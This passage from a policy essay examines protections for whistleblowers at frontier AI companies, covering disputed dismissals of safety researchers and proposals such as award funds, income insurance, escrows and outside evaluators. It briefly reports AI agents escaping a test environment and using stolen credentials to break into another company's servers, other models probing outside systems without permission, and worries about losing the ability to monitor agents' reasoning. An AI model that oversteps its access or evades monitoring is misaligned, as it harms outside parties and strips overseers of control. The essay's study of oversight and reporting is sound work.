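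A second dispute shows how hard it is to prove why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The timing is suspicious, but safety staff object to launches as part of their job, so nearly any dismissal on such a team will follow an objection.

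### The dismissals of October 2026

In the most important recent case, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Geo News also reports that they allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

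Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but wouldn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to catch its agents misbehaving by monitoring their reasoning.

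Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang warned that everyone still at OpenAI would conclude from the dismissals that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

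On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It said a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders said they forgive mistakes made in good faith, had championed the three researchers' work, and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that monitoring is important, and said they were completing contracts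 with outside assessors. They didn't say what the three had shared, explaining that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

If the three researchers had permission to share the information, OpenAI's reason for firing them is weak. If they passed on secrets that METR didn't need, a company could reasonably fire them even if they meant well. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a manager who is tired of someone's warnings may look harder for a breach of the rules and punish it more severely. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

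The best evidence would be the messages to METR, the permissions OpenAI gave, and its treatment of other staff who shared similar material. A court could demand all of this, but the law might only partly protect the three employees. SB 53 probably covers some safety researchers, and it could protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if they concerned a catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

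OpenAI's remaining staff have to judge their own risk without seeing that evidence. Even if the company was right to dismiss the three, colleagues who don't know which messages broke the rules may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. A few days before the dismissals, David Robinson, a senior member of the company's safety team, quit and published his criticism of OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*, Geo News reports.

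## Which reporting schemes could work at a frontier AI developer?

The people hardest to help at a frontier AI developer are specialists who know of a danger that only two or three colleagues are also aware of, especially if it breaks no law. Insurance against lost pay and a secure way to reach a qualified outsider would probably help them more than a cash prize or a prediction market. Surveys, escrows and markets suit problems that many employees know about. Most of these ideas are still proposals.

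Suppose 12 people test whether a new model can help with biological weapons. If a report quotes their results, one of the 12 probably wrote it. The industry is also relatively tight-knit, as Beri and Baker note, so a whistleblower may lose friends and job prospects at several companies at once.

These employees also hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $1 million to $1.3 million in shares over four years, before any change in the share price. Sayidali and colleagues say that staff at a private company can often sell their shares only in sales the company controls, which gives the company further leverage over them.

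The evidence is often sensitive, since a test report may reveal how the company trained a model or how to get past its safeguards. The harm may also come late or happen only once. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and it typically lasted about three years, so even a slow report could stop some of it, but a warning about a dangerous model may do little good after the release.

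| Scheme | Use at AI companies by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous hotline | OpenAI and Anthropic have them |
| Complaint to the SEC | OpenAI whistleblowers filed one in July 2024, according to AIWI |
| Legal defence fund | Non-profits have offered grants and advice |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it |
| Internal forecasting market | Google has run one, with some questions on AI progress |
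| AI reward office, income insurance, NASA-style immunity, escrow, garbled survey, market on misconduct | No well-known example, though companies may have tried some privately |

### A government reward office

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations to policymakers who want to set up an office for tips about AI companies:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh the expected gain from breaking the law.
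3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Use strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
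10. Consider adding an advice service for people who aren't sure they have grounds to report.

Their 30 cases support some of these ideas much better than others. Retaliation was common, and at least four whistleblowers, three of them employees of private companies, received death threats. But the sample leaves out witnesses who stayed silent, so it can't show how many of them would have come forward with better protection. It offers even less support for anonymity, since only four people sought it and two of them later lost it.

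Few of the 30 had a legal way to claim a payment, so Beri and Baker base their argument for rewards almost entirely on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record. They acknowledge that experiments conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral motivation to report. Their advice on staffing comes from criticism of the SEC's programme.

The sample also differs from the AI industry. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and only six cases involved safety violations. Even if the results are applied only to other famous cases, a figure of 50% from a sample this small has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The recommendations are sensible, but an office should test them as it uses them.

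### Awards and insurance

In the economic theory that Beri and Baker cite, the best award rises with both the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's loss from reporting it. They expect both to be high in AI, and suggest paying a larger share of the penalty than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless the penalties are very large. The award should always be smaller than the penalty. If a $1 million penalty brought a $1.5 million award, a company and an employee could arrange an offence and split the extra $500,000.

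Suppose an engineer has $2 million in equity and a 30% chance of losing it if she reports. Her expected loss is $600,000. If she has a 5% chance of an award, it must be worth

$600,000 / 0.05 = $12 million

to offset that loss. A 30% share of a $1 million penalty is only $300,000, and a 5% chance of it is worth $15,000. To produce a $12 million award at that rate, the penalty would have to be $40 million.

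Legislators could separate the award from the penalty by making developers pay into a fixed fund. A panel could then reward a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and nobody could earn a larger award by waiting for the fine to grow. But without a court case to establish the facts, the panel would have to decide whether the danger was real. It could pay when independent experts confirm the main technical claim, even if the company has fixed the problem and no harm follows.

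Income insurance would deal with the engineer's loss more directly by paying her if she reported and then lost her shares. On the figures above, it would cost the funder as much on average as the award.

| | 5% chance of a $12 million award | Insurance that replaces $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per report | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance that she loses her shares and gets nothing | 28.5% | 0% |
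| Chance that she ends up richer | 5% | 0% |

The first column assumes that the award and the loss are independent. Most people would surely prefer the insurance if the shares were most of what they owned. AIWI reports that the roughly $2 million Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI was 85% of his family's net worth.

An insurer couldn't sell this cover only to people who asked for it, because most buyers would already be planning to report. A policy covering all staff would be cheap. If five people at a company of 5,000 made serious reports each year, each facing the same risk as the engineer, payouts would average $3 million a year, or $600 per employee.

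The harder problem is deciding which dismissals are retaliation. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first and then claim on the insurance. The insurer could exclude people who had already received a formal warning, though a manager who suspected a report was coming might issue a warning first. Paying 80% of the loss instead of all of it would also discourage some false claims.

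Of these forms of support, only legal help is already available to AI whistleblowers. AIWI's *Whistleblower Defense Funds for AI Insiders* lists organisations that offer free lawyers and grants, though each can refuse any case. One, LASST, also helps a whistleblower's supporters, such as journalists and relatives, according to AIWI's *LASST*. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked LASST's fund as inactive in April 2026.

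AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who are unsure whether what they see is cause for concern. They can ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This is a private version of Beri and Baker's tenth recommendation, and it could help an engineer who can't tell whether a strange test result is dangerous.

### Extending the federal bill

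The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would protect some warnings about legal dangers. Gitau and colleagues support it but propose changes, including these:

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Courts may not count unvested shares as lost pay | Include equity in the double back pay |
| The bill leaves out people who work for outside evaluators | Cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement |
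| Secrecy agreements deter people before they report | Ban agreements that discourage protected reports |
| Foreign staff may lose their visas with their jobs | Let them stay and work while their complaint is pending |
| Employees struggle to prove why they lost their jobs | Presume retaliation within 90 days of a report, unless the employer rebuts it |
| Back pay costs a rich company very little | Add fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation |

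They also want to remove a phrase that limits protection to cases where the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. The tester's company, which put a weak filter on a model that gives advice about viruses, could argue that the filter was an appropriate response and that the law therefore doesn't protect her. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, which should help her, but she would have to risk her job before a court decided what "appropriately respond" meant.

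The ban on silencing agreements has a precedent in a rule that lets the SEC punish companies for imposing them, even if nobody is silenced. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They add that companies keep writing such agreements because the agreements deter reporting even when no court would enforce them.

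On safety teams, almost any dismissal would come within 90 days of somebody raising a concern, so the 90-day presumption might require employers to justify even routine dismissals in court. Congress could limit the presumption to formal reports.

Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of 1% of revenue, but only for retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in sales, that would be $50 million. If legislators used the same scale for safety violations, an award of 30% of the fine could reach $15 million, enough to cover the engineer's expected loss at 5% odds.

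Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. But the office of one of its sponsors says it would also replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress would need to make sure that employees kept SB 53's protections.

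### Who could play NASA's part?

A system like NASA's would suit honest mistakes in testing. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. An engineer who finds that she left a test machine connected to the internet could warn other companies before they make the same mistake.

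The US aviation regulator encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by waiving its penalty. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so their employers would have to offer the protection. A company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days, unless it caused serious harm or the person had tried to hide it. Legislators could similarly waive fines for companies that report their mistakes. Neither promise would help someone who wanted to expose a manager for falsifying a test.

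The recipient of reports would need technical skill and should have no power to punish. Private evaluators have the skill, but they depend on developers for access and may not want to upset them. Lau and colleagues report that California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. A certified body might be more independent if developers couldn't choose it or cut off its funding. A government research agency with no enforcement role would be closest to NASA's role in aviation safety reporting. A law would have to stop the agency from passing reporters' names to regulators, except in cases such as crimes.

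Removing names from reports would protect people less than it does in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models. A detailed account of a model escaping from a test environment might identify the company, and perhaps the team. The agency could send a general warning at once and publish the details only after several companies had reported similar mistakes.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harms that occur after a model's release. That would be useful too, but many near misses happen during testing, before release.

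### Which teams are large enough for surveys and escrows?

A garbled survey hides true reports among false ones that software plants. If the software changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes" at random, a company needs about 100 answers to detect a problem that 10% of staff report, and about 400 to detect one that 5% report. These sample sizes put the estimate two standard errors above zero. Planting a fixed number of false reports would allow smaller groups but protect respondents less.

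The 12 people who test for biological risks are therefore too few for a question such as "Has anyone pressed you to leave out or change a safety result in the past six months?", but a research division of 1,000 would be large enough. If many people answered yes, directors would have reason to investigate further, though they wouldn't know where to look. An outside institute could ask the same question at several developers, so staff wouldn't have to trust their own employer's software.

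An escrow needs fewer people, but they must all know about the same problem. If each of the 12 testers has an independent 15% chance of depositing a report, there is a 56% chance that at least two will do so, compared with 6% if only three people know about the problem. Two engineers may also describe the same danger in different words, so a safety escrow would need to match reports using a fixed list of models and problem types.

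A second, matching report could easily arrive after the release. An escrow could avoid this by letting people choose in advance to have their report opened if no match has appeared two weeks before the planned release date. An engineer who chose this would give up the assurance that she wasn't reporting alone, but her warning would arrive while the developer could still act on it.

### A cautious market pilot

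A developer could start by testing a market on misconduct with existing records, because a warning can't change whether they were falsified. Suppose it has 60 records of safety tests. Before trading starts, an outside auditor secretly picks 20 at random to check against the original data.

Staff then trade contracts on all 60 records. Each contract pays 100 points if the auditor finds a serious mismatch for that record. Everyone starts with the same number of points, and the best traders win small prizes. The question is the same for every record, so nobody has to reveal a suspicion by proposing a question.

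The auditor must review a random sample of 20 records, plus up to ten more whose contracts stay above an average price of 30 points for three days. An engineer who knows that a record is false can help trigger the review that proves her right by trading on it. The company refunds trades on records that nobody checks. A manager could still push the price for his record below the threshold, but the random sample might include it.

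Each group of 25 employees would share a trading account. An outside operator would combine the group's orders into one daily trade, so the company would see only the group's position. The 12 biological testers should all be in the same group, because a large bet from a group with only one tester would point to that person. Sharing prizes would weaken the incentive, but the prizes would be too small to compensate members for a serious risk anyway.

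The company should decide beforehand what would count as success:

- Prices predict the results for the 20 random records better than the compliance office's own forecasts.
- The records that traders flag contain more faults than the random sample. If a tenth of all records were faulty, four or more faults among ten flagged records would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.
- The reviews uncover a serious fault that no hotline report or routine check had raised.

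The pilot would fail if prices were no more accurate than the office's forecasts or if too few people traded. The company should stop it at once if a manager tries to find out who placed a bet, if someone tampers with a record to win a bet, or if staff start trading on problems they would otherwise have reported. The random sample would contain perhaps two faults, too few for one round to show whether the prices were more accurate, so the company would need to run several rounds.

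Even a successful pilot wouldn't show much about whether the scheme could expose a secret that three people share, and a developer shouldn't increase the stakes in the hope of getting one of them to report it.

### Reports to outsiders

Internal schemes can't help much when executives already know about a danger. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported in late September 2026 that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about poor supervision of model tests, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If that is right, a report through another internal channel would only have repeated the warning.

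Outside experts can judge a technical warning without worrying about the launch date. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators internal access. Those promises alone don't allow staff to bring concerns to the evaluators, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees have reason to want that permission in writing.

Companies have good reasons for secrecy too. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They think the federal bill sensibly protects warnings about dangers only when they go to officials or people inside the company. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also argues that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests. An outside evaluator may have weaker security than the developer, and nobody can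 take back a stolen model or a method for misusing one.

Agreed bounds on what staff may disclose could meet much of this objection. A developer and an outside body could decide in advance that employees may share:

- the name of the model and the test
- the result, in general terms
- the date, and who made the decision.

Employees would not be allowed to share the model, its code, the training methods or instructions for misuse. They would know which messages were safe to send, and a company that dismissed someone for sharing too much could cite a written standard. The rules would have to let employees share enough for an expert to recognise a serious danger. If the result alone wasn't enough, the expert could ask to inspect the evidence at the company's offices.

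An inspector could protect the details further by meeting employees in a room without phones or computers and taking away only notes that stay within the bounds. If the inspector interviewed all 12 testers every three months and routinely asked for records from several tests, neither the interviews nor the requests would suggest that any of them had reported something.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six ways for countries to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It favours "narrowly scoped, non-public" reports. Such programmes need little new technology, but they work less well when only a few, loyal people know about a violation. Those people could also hide it from an inspector.

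Gitau and colleagues would go further and sometimes protect employees who tell the public. An employee would need to have already reported the problem without an adequate response, or to reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or that the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The protection would never cover classified information. They argue that this could burden companies less than detailed risk regulation. But an employee who wrongly judges a danger to be imminent could do lasting damage by going public, so giving employees an official they can reach within a day would be safer.

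That official would also need some power over the release. A law could let the official delay it for, say, ten days if two independent experts agreed that a report described a plausible and severe danger. Companies would object to the cost, and a rival's release might make the delay seem pointless. But without this power, an engineer could report a danger safely and accurately, and the company could still release the model the next day.
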